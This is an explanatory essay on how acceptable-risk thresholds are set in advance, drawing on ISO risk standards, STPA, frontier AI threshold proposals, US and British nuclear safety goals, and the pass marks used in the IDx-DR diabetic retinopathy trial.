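# Defining unacceptable outcomes before building an AI system: how risk tolerance thresholds are set and who sets them

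## What it means to set the limits first

In engineering and regulation, setting risk limits in advance means writing down, before anyone builds a system, which outcomes it must never cause, how much risk of harm is acceptable and how well it must perform. Aviation and nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own limits. The basic vocabulary and the usual order of steps come from outside AI.

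### Vocabulary and sequence

*Risk*, in safety work, means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death is therefore a far greater risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rash. The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, known as Guide 51. (ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national standards bodies.) *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Because some always remains, Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not *tolerable*, rather than freedom from all risk. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

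In ISO's later vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces, *risk tolerance* is the readiness of an organisation or another interested party to bear residual risk in order to achieve its objectives. This differs from Guide 51, where the acceptable level of risk depends on what society values. Under the later definition, a company can have its own risk tolerance, whether or not the people exposed to the risk share it.

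Under ISO's general standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), an organisation first specifies "the amount and type of risk that it may or may not take", taking into account its obligations and the views of stakeholders. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each possibility is, and compares the results with its criteria. If a risk exceeds them, the organisation adds safeguards or abandons the activity. It reassesses the remaining risk after each round of safeguards until the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sequence to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. It calls the five stages planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and places the acceptance criteria in planning.

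The order matters because risk evaluation compares the results of an analysis with the criteria, and an organisation that picks its criteria after the analysis can fit them to the results. Still, ISO calls risk criteria "dynamic" and expects organisations to keep reviewing them, and Guide 51 requires another review when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable. Both documents are guidance, not law. A revised draft of ISO's *Risk management* went to ballot in January 2026.

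### From a loss to a number

The standards leave open how to work out what a system must not do. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains for working engineers. It starts from harms rather than from parts that might break, because in many accidents nothing breaks. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs gave off false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

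STPA sets limits in its first stage. In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and proposes drug doses, which a nurse then approves or rejects.

Before analysis or design begins, the stakeholders list the losses they find unacceptable, which are the outcomes the system must not produce. They start with what they value and turn each value into a loss. Patients value their health, so the first entry is "a patient dies or suffers injury", and the hospital might add "confidential records leak". A loss does not mention a component or a cause, so "the model invents a dose" would not belong on the list.

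A **hazard** is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. It has to be something the designers can control, such as what appears on the screen, rather than how tired the nurse is. One hazard is therefore "the assistant proposes a dose above the maximum for that patient". In the worst case, the nurse approves it without checking. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because "the assistant proposes an unsafe dose" doesn't define which doses are unsafe.

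The team now restates the hazard as a constraint: "the assistant must not propose a dose above the maximum for that patient." A second constraint requires that, if the assistant does propose such a dose, someone or something must detect it and stop it from reaching the patient. Neither constraint prescribes a technology, so the designers can still choose among solutions.

To write a measurable requirement, the team asks what it would have to control to prevent the hazard. Kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so an assistant that relies on an old kidney test may propose too high a dose. The requirement might read, "the assistant must withhold its proposal if the latest kidney test is more than ___ hours old." The handbook's example about aircraft brakes also leaves the number blank, requiring deceleration within "TBD seconds" of landing (TBD means "to be determined"). STPA supplies the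 form of the limit but not its value, which has to come from somewhere else.

For the kidney test, doctors could probably supply it. The hazard as a whole is harder. Suppose the assistant makes 200,000 proposals a year, nurses miss one in 20 of the excessive doses, and one in ten of the patients who receive such a dose suffers serious injury. Suppose also that the hospital will tolerate one such injury a year. If *r* is the share of proposals that exceed the maximum, then

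200,000 × *r* × 1/20 × 1/10 ≤ 1, which gives *r* ≤ 1/1,000.

The hospital now has a limit of one excessive dose per 1,000 proposals. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets it, testers would need about 3,000 representative cases without a single excessive dose.

Most of the inputs to that calculation are facts that someone could measure, but accepting one injury a year is a choice. A hospital that would accept only one injury in ten years needs an error rate ten times lower, given the same evidence. The facts can also change after the test. If nurses come to trust the assistant and start missing half of the excessive doses, an assistant that errs once per 1,000 proposals will injure ten patients a year while still meeting its error limit.

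Leveson would probably object to part of this arithmetic. In the handbook's introduction she argues that probabilities suit failures that occur at random, and that software and human beings do not behave randomly. An assistant could be right for thousands of adults and wrong for every premature baby, and the problem would not be visible in an average error rate. A careful team would keep the constraint as written and treat the error rate as partial evidence that the assistant meets it.

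### Kinds of limit

The hospital's limit of one injury a year is a risk threshold, and its one in 1,000 is a performance threshold. AI developers and regulators also use other kinds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk, capability and compute thresholds, and is the source of the aviation and EU figures below.

| Limit | What it measures | Example |
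|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | US aviation: failures that prevent safe flight and landing, at most one per billion flight-hours |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | The model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen |
| Compute threshold | Computing operations used in training | The EU AI Act's line at 10²⁵ operations |
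| Performance threshold | Accuracy or error rate | At most one excessive dose per 1,000 proposals |
| Red line | Whether a capability, behaviour or use is present at all | The assistant never administers a drug itself |

Risk thresholds track harm most closely, but the risk is hard to estimate for frontier AI. Aviation has long records and failures that engineers understand. Frontier AI has few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A risk threshold also means little unless it is clear what it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict because the old limits added up to 90 in a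 million.

Capability thresholds are a step further from harm. A model that could help someone make a pathogen hurts nobody until a person with the will and the means gets access to it, so the capability shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Testers can already measure capabilities, though, which is largely why capability thresholds have become the most common kind in AI companies' safety policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company can also derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold.

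Training compute is an even less direct measure of risk, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It appeals to developers because they can measure it easily and forecast it early. But better algorithms let smaller models do what once took larger ones, and some very large models are harmless. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would both use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

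How well a performance threshold tracks harm depends on how closely the test resembles real use and on what happens after an error, as with the nurses. A red line rules something out entirely, whatever safeguards are in place, so it is simple to apply but sensitive to wording. For example, a rule that an assistant must never administer drugs still lets it propose a fatal dose that a nurse approves. A capability threshold can come close to a red line, depending on the response attached to it. Ziosi and colleagues found that some AI developers attach "do not release" or "stop development" to a threshold, while others attach extra safeguards.

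Many AI developers now judge *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to a baseline such as the world without it or a competitor's model. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually sensible where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. But if each company compares its new model with a rival's latest one, the baseline keeps moving, and the total risk can climb even though each increase looks small.

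### Deciding early

The main reason to set a limit early is that a developer has already paid for a system by the time it works, so finding the risk too high would waste the investment. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies therefore have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they find is acceptable, and that setting a limit beforehand prevents this. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a count of cases, but AI companies seem unlikely to be immune to those incentives. The Frontier Model Forum adds that safeguards against the most severe harms can take a long time to build, so a developer who knows the limit in advance can start on them sooner.

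A company that cannot move its limit may still be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead, and estimates that rest on expert judgement leave plenty of room for that. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have companies split a risk into stages and give each stage to different people. For example, one expert might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a biological agent and another how much it helps with release, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate.

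The main argument against setting limits first is that developers may not yet know enough to set them. Ziosi and colleagues question when a developer of frontier AI can know enough to set objectives, because the systems keep changing and sensible objectives depend partly on later analysis. A strict limit also gives no protection when the estimate used to show that a system meets it is badly wrong, which happens even in mature industries. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight-hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

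Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide what risk is acceptable every time they release a model, without saying so, and that it is better to start on a hard question early. They concede, though, that until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

The objection that developers know too little to set limits early applies more to some steps than others. The hospital could name a patient's death as a prohibited outcome while knowing nothing about the assistant, but it would need to know how often nurses catch mistakes before it could sensibly set an acceptable error rate. The case for deciding early is therefore strong for losses and constraints but weaker for numerical limits, which will often need revision. Revising them brings back the temptation to choose limits that the model can meet. A company that loosens its limit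 just after a model has exceeded it may have learned something, or may simply want to release the model. Outsiders are unlikely to know which unless the company has published the old limit and its reasons for changing it.

Even people who set risk limits carefully arrive at very different numbers. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in use range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators use three main methods. Most copy a figure from another industry or country, some look at the risks that people already accept in activities such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits. Who sets the limits also varies. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies have mostly written their own thresholds, although Koessler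 and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do it. Judging whether a limit deserves trust therefore requires knowing who chose the number and how.

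## Nuclear power: a public number for tolerable risk

In the 1980s, nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain each published limits on the risk of death that a power station may impose on the people around it. Both published much of their reasoning, so outsiders can check how they chose the limits.

### The American safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the US. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC promised to state its approach to safety explicitly. It published trial goals in 1983, spent two years evaluating them and adopted a final version in 1986.

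The goals start from a principle: a plant should not add significantly to the risks its neighbours already face. The NRC then put a number on "significantly". As NRC staff later restated it, the average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1% of the risk from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. Accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the sum is

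5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000.

A neighbour may therefore bear an extra risk of up to 5 in 10 million a year. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from a plant to 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Cancer kills roughly 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, so that goal allows about 2 in a million a year.

The 0.1% figure was a choice that accident statistics alone could not settle. The NRC adopted it after public comments and workshops, in which many people from the industry argued for 1% and said that 0.1% would be hard to achieve. Because the limit is a percentage of the other risks people face, it would, read literally, let reactors become more dangerous if more Americans died in car crashes. Both goals also count only deaths, so an accident that emptied a city for decades without killing anyone would barely count toward either.

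A designer cannot test a reactor against a risk of 5 in 10 million, so the NRC needed targets closer to the machinery. Before a reactor accident can kill a neighbour, the fuel in the core has to overheat, radioactive material has to escape from the building, and the neighbour has to receive a lethal dose. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a target for core damage of at most once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. It later added a target of once in 100,000 years for a large release that happens before the neighbours can leave. Suppose someone living within a mile would have a 3% chance of dying in such a release. A plant that just meets the target then imposes an annual risk of

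1/100,000 × 3/100 = 3/10,000,000,

which is within the goal of 5 in 10 million.

Core damage is a more practical target than deaths because it depends mostly on pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, while deaths also depend on the weather and on how quickly people evacuate. A fleet can still have accidents when every reactor meets the target. If 100 reactors each exactly met it, the fleet would suffer core damage about once a century.

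Although the 1986 policy was not a regulation, it influenced the guidelines the NRC uses to decide whether to require changes at existing plants. Koessler and colleagues consider this use of a risk threshold unusual, because most industries compare risk estimates with the threshold directly, whereas US nuclear regulators use it to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds for AI in a similarly indirect way, to help set capability thresholds.

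Either way, the result depends on the calculated frequencies, which can be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely.

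### Britain's two limits

Britain's numbers came out of a planning dispute. The state electricity company, the Central Electricity Generating Board, wanted to build a reactor called Sizewell B on the Suffolk coast, and Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry. According to a later account by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that included the government's nuclear inspectors, Layfield noted that the company's safety criteria differed from the inspectors' criteria. In his 1986 report, he also complained that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation, and he asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

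HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it wrote for the general public. The government invited comments until 6 May 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. The lawyer Michael Barnes then examined the document closely in a second inquiry, which concerned a proposed station at Hinkley Point. HSE revised the document in 1992, and the figures below come from that revision.

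HSE distinguishes a *tolerable* risk from an *acceptable* one. People tolerate a risk when they will live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is. The framework therefore has two limits. HSE regards a risk above the upper limit as intolerable in any ordinary circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator need not ask for improvements. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

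| Annual risk of death to one person | What it marks | HSE's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any one large plant | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Barnes's proposal, which HSE thought achievable |
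| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home |

HSE's limits for the public apply to an individual's risk of death in a year. Koessler and colleagues quote them as "per plant-year", which could suggest one death for every 10,000 years that a plant runs. But if 10,000 people lived around a plant and each faced an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the plant would kill one of them a year on average. HSE expected real risks to be far lower, and estimated that most people near a station that met its standards would face about 1 in a million, although a handful might slightly exceed the 1 in 100,000 benchmark.

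ALARP is a legal duty that requires the operator to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Suppose 5,000 people live near a station and each faces an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. A new filter would halve that risk for the station's remaining 40 years, preventing one death on average (5,000 × 1/200,000 × 40 = 1). If the filter costs £6 million and the government values preventing a death at £2 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it. Under ALARP, the operator would have to argue that paying three times the benefit is *grossly* disproportionate, and that argument might fail. The closer a risk is to the upper limit, the more HSE expects the operator to spend relative to the benefit. Near the lower limit, it may not be worth spending anything.

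Some of HSE's reasoning for the limits is weak. It had evidence about the risks workers tolerated, since only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded 1 in 1,000. But for the public, it simply considered it "clear" that the limit should be at least ten times stricter. The resulting limit equals the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, which HSE presents as a coincidence. Barnes had wanted no member of the public to face a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 from the Hinkley Point station. HSE made this a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it, and kept the looser limit for industry in general. It declined to adopt his limit of 1 in 5,000 for the *average* worker because an operator could lower the average by including staff who never go near the radiation.

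Limits on individual risk also don't account for a disaster's effects on society, such as making land unusable. For such accidents, HSE looked at dangers that Britain already lived with. The industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the annual chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that society might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which it could choose to do without.

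### Five ways to choose a number

Both regulators relied on methods that researchers had been arguing about since the late 1960s. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that past behaviour shows how much risk society accepts, a method now called **revealed preference**. He estimated the risk of death per hour of activities such as hunting, skiing and flying, and compared it with the money people spent on or earned from them. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also found that the accepted risk is roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit.

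HSE's limit for workers rests on an argument of this kind and has the same weakness. It assumes that people knew the risk and had a real alternative, which may not be true of a miner in a town with one pit. HSE notes in an appendix that asbestos led to the early deaths of many thousands of people who had worked with it years before, and the fact that they went to work is hardly evidence that they accepted the danger.

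The alternative is to ask people, a method called **expressed preference**. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that existing levels show what people accept, but they tolerated more risk where they saw more benefit. This small group of civic-minded people was not representative of the public. They also didn't have to pay for the safety they asked for, and might have accepted a less safe reactor if a safer one meant higher electricity bills.

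**Comparison with other risks** produced the American 0.1% and several of the British figures. It is easy to explain but also easy to get wrong. HSE points out that a national average risk of one in 20 million for hang-gliding would be meaningless, since most people never do it. For those who did, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 670. Someone killed in an accident also typically loses about 35 years of life, against about 15 for someone who dies of a cancer caused by radiation, so counting the two deaths equally overstates the harm from radiation. However, comparing death rates also ignores the fact that many people dread radiation more than other hazards.

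Cost-benefit analysis compares harms and safeguards in money, so someone has to set a monetary value on a life. The NRC has used a value of $5,200 per person-rem (one rem of radiation dose to one person), which it obtained by multiplying about $9 million per death prevented by a risk of fatal harm of roughly 6 in 10,000 per rem. Such calculations can also obscure who bears the risk. HSE's example is a dam that endangers the people living near it and benefits people further away. Discounting future harms creates another problem, because at a rate of 5% a year, a death a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. HSE reports that nuclear regulators thought it inappropriate to discount future health effects in this way.

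The remaining method is **professional judgement**, which fills the gaps in all the others. In 1988 HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then raised its estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for human error and other factors it could not calculate. By 1992 it had concluded that such factors would multiply the chance of a large release by less than ten. Experienced engineers are probably the best people to make that estimate, but outsiders can do little to check it. Engineering experience also doesn't settle how much risk is worth bearing, which is a value judgement, and HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's risks against its benefits.

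Fischhoff and four co-authors compared such methods in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), which grew out of a study for the NRC. They concluded that no single method was adequate, and that there is no universally acceptable level of risk because people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits. A reactor with a given risk may be a good choice if the alternative is a coal plant, but a bad one if something cheaper and safer is available. This is a serious problem for any fixed number, though perhaps less so for ALARP, under which the operator has to keep looking for a better option even after meeting the limit.

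### Removing the duty to go lower

American rules on everyday radiation exposure, which are separate from the accident goals, have long had a similar structure. Dose limits set a maximum, and the ALARA principle requires operators to go further and keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". ALARA assumes the *linear no-threshold model*, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose and no dose is entirely safe. If the model is right, every reduction prevents some harm, but if doses below a certain level are harmless, reducing them further wastes money. Researchers struggle to separate cancers caused by radiation from all the others, which makes the evidence at low doses hard to interpret (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

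On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which instructed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order says they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". By March 2026 the Department of Energy had already cut mentions of ALARA, as Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements*.

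The NRC released its own proposal on 1 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers it potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The proposal would keep the dose limits for workers and the public but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which would require operators to take stricter precautions as workers' doses neared the limit. The NRC argues that the linear model may lead to overly cautious measures at low doses, and that the new approach is less subjective. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was only removing ambiguity, according to ABC News's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because working in areas of higher radiation is slow and expensive.

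Critics doubt that the change is so small. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, but not above the cap. His organisation also points out, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, that the NRC confirmed the basic science behind the linear model while proposing to drop the principle based on it. The remaining dose limits are also based on that model, according to Nuclear News's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

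The US limit for the public is 100 millirem a year, a dose that HSE associated with an annual risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 when it assessed radiation workers. That is five times its benchmark for new nuclear stations and 50 times the risk that it called broadly acceptable. Few people, if any, receive that much from a power station, partly because ALARA, good design and commercial incentives have kept doses down. The proposal would remove ALARA. Since the NRC still accepts the linear model, its best argument is about clarity and cost. The industry has a point that a duty to keep improving gives operators no fixed target, but the duty reduces risk by requiring them to keep lowering doses where they reasonably can.

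According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency 18 months to finish its new rules, so the deadline was 23 November 2026. In mid-November the radiation rule still appeared to be a proposal, but other changes were further along. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support licence applications with data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). In November it announced that its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC (2026) had also told state radiation officials in a February letter that its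 rules now go through the review that the White House applies to other agencies, which changes how and when the NRC consults outsiders.

### Failure records and stable designs

Despite their weaknesses, the nuclear limits came with a way to check whether a plant met them. In the procedure HSE describes, analysts start with records of how often each kind of component fails, add estimates of human reliability and work out how much radioactivity each failure would release. They then calculate the dose a person at a particular spot would receive in different weather, and add up the risks from all the significant failures. This works because pumps and valves have long failure records and reactors change slowly. A British operator cannot make a significant modification until inspectors have assessed it, so past failure data still largely apply to the current plant.

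Even here, the method was weaker where records were missing or designs were new. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors was much less reliable in use than risk assessors had claimed. HSE was wary of software because experiments had shown that programmers working independently on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes, so a backup program may fail along with the original. In 1988 it had suggested limiting a whole programme of modern reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it preferred to set a limit for each plant, partly because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry.

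Frontier AI has these problems to a much greater degree. A large AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates. Ziosi and colleagues note that what it can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the systems around it. Developers also keep changing the models. A narrow system that does one task and is no longer being changed is closer to a reactor in this respect. The developer of a general-purpose model could adopt the British limit of 1 in 10,000, but would have no reliable way to show that the model met it.

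## An eye-disease detector: pass marks agreed before the trial

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is an AI system that looks for one disease, diabetic retinopathy, in one kind of photograph. Because the task is so narrow, its developer could set a pass mark in advance and then test whether the software met it. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software to give a result without a doctor reading the images, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine.

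A clinic worker photographs each eye twice, and the software returns one of three results. If it detects "more than mild" disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should be retested later. If the photographs are too poor to read, the clinic should repeat the test or refer the patient anyway.

### Two kinds of mistake

A test like this can miss someone who has the disease or send someone who doesn't have it to a specialist. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. **Specificity** is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both matter, because software that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless for deciding who should see a specialist.

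The developer, IDx, set its pass marks before the trial at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. Software that only just passed would produce

200 × 15% = 30 missed cases and 800 × 17.5% = 140 needless referrals.

It would refer 310 people, of whom 170 (55%) would have the disease. That percentage depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had it, about four in five referrals would be needless, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

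Software of this kind typically gives each patient a score and flags those above a cut-off. Developers can lower the cut-off to catch more disease, but the software will then also refer more people who don't have it. Suppose a lower cut-off raised sensitivity to 90% and reduced specificity to 72.5%. The clinic would find ten more cases and make 80 more needless referrals, which is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least eight times as bad as a needless referral. Accuracy tests can't determine that ratio, because it is a judgement about harms.

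The FDA explained its judgement in its decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*. The agency reasoned that a needless referral adds little risk because people with diabetes should have a specialist examine their eyes every year anyway. A missed case can delay treatment, but the disease progresses slowly and a later test may catch it. Both reasons depend on the health system. Where specialists are scarce, 140 needless appointments could delay treatment for people who are losing their sight, and a later test helps only the patients who return for it.

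The right trade-off also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. They also cite three studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. If half of the 200 patients saw an ophthalmologist who caught 73% of cases, 73 cases would be found. Software that barely passed would find 170 if all 200 took the test at their usual clinic. But if half of the people it correctly referred went to a specialist, only 85 would get further care.

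### Where the numbers came from

*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, reports that IDx and the FDA had no earlier approval to guide them. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded IDx, designed the trial with colleagues, and the company paid for it. The FDA advised on the statistics, the design and the *endpoints*, the measurements that would decide whether the trial had succeeded. According to the trial paper, the pass marks of 85% and 82.5% reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements".

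A trial can only estimate accuracy, and the estimate is less precise when fewer patients enrol. The plan therefore also set floors of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a true value below either floor. To work out how many patients they needed, the statisticians assumed a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. Floors closer to those figures would have required a larger trial.

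Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, instead put the FDA's thresholds at 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. They say these came from a Delphi process, in which experts typically answer questions over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. The two accounts probably fit together, because 80% is the midpoint of the 2018 figures for both sensitivity (75% and 85%) and specificity (77.5% and 82.5%).

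Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), some of them FDA staff, discuss what such requirements have to balance in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*. Strict requirements burden developers and may leave patients without a useful system. But one system can test hundreds of millions of people, while a clinician sees at most about 40,000 in a career, so a flaw in the software can do much more harm. The first consideration supports looser requirements and the second supports stricter ones, but neither produces a figure of 80% by itself.

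### The trial

Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a wider set of images and a scan of the retina, which expert readers in Wisconsin graded without knowing the software's result. A contractor locked the software and withheld the results from IDx until the trial ended. Partway through, as the plan allowed, the researchers began seeking out patients with high blood sugar to ensure there were enough cases of retinopathy.

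Of the 900 participants, 819 had complete results. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The main analysis, which adjusted specificity for the extra high-risk patients, gave 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The figures for the same imaginary clinic of 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | Needless referrals |
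|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor that the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% | 50 | 180 |
| Pass mark | 85% | 82.5% | 30 | 140 |
| Trial result | 87.2% | 90.7% | 26 | 74 |

Specificity clearly passed, since even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 88.3%, was above the pass mark. The interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. That is well above the 75% floor, but a true sensitivity of 82%, which would mean 36 missed cases, remained possible. The paper describes the software as having exceeded 85%, which is true of the best estimate but not of the whole interval.

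An almost identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to less selected patients, inexperienced photographers and a more demanding reference standard (the expert grading that counts as the right answer). In their 2024 trial of a handheld version, sensitivity per eye was 97.3% when experts graded the same photographs the software had used, but 79.6% when they graded the fuller set. A pass mark therefore means little unless the developer also fixes the reference standard in advance.

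### More misses, more patients

The handheld version uses a cheaper camera and one photograph per eye. The researchers enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites and found a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2% per patient. Both fell short of the 2018 pass marks, but the trial succeeded because the floors were still 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. In the clinic of 1,000, this version would miss 37 cases. In the trial, it also missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, although Abràmoff and colleagues say that none of those eyes qualified for immediate treatment and that experts shown the same photographs missed them too.

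Their defence is that a cheaper camera will reach more people. Multiplying sensitivity by the share of patients who get a usable result gives

0.872 × 0.961 = 0.838 for the original and 0.815 × 0.958 = 0.781 for the handheld version.

The ratio is 1.07, so the handheld version finds more disease overall if it reaches at least 7% more patients. That seems achievable, since the largest study the paper cites found that only 15.3% of Americans with diabetes have regular eye exams. The argument works for the population as a whole, but patients whose clinic would otherwise have bought the better camera are worse off.

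### What the company writes and the regulator checks

A medical device can give inaccurate results, but its software can also fail, expose data or confuse its operator. The international standard for managing such hazards is ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*, whose current edition dates from 2019. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

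Top management must first write a policy for setting those criteria. The policy must be based on regulations and international standards, and take into account the state of the art and "known stakeholder concerns", according to the clause quoted in Outsourced Pharma (2020). The company then uses the policy to set criteria for each product or product family. ISO (2020), in its guidance on the standard, advises doing this before the risk assessment. If nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, the criteria can be based on severity alone. The remaining steps resemble those in ISO's general standard. The company must keep collecting information after the product goes on sale.

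Policies can differ a great deal. A sample policy from the Johner Institute, a consultancy, rules out any device that could cause catastrophic harm such as death, which the institute notes could keep some products off the market. Another of its sample rules bars companies from considering economic factors when they decide how to reduce risk, whereas a British nuclear operator may weigh cost under ALARP. BSI's *Medical device risk management by ISO 14971* warns that a chart of likelihood against severity, which many companies would probably draw up, is not a criterion on its own.

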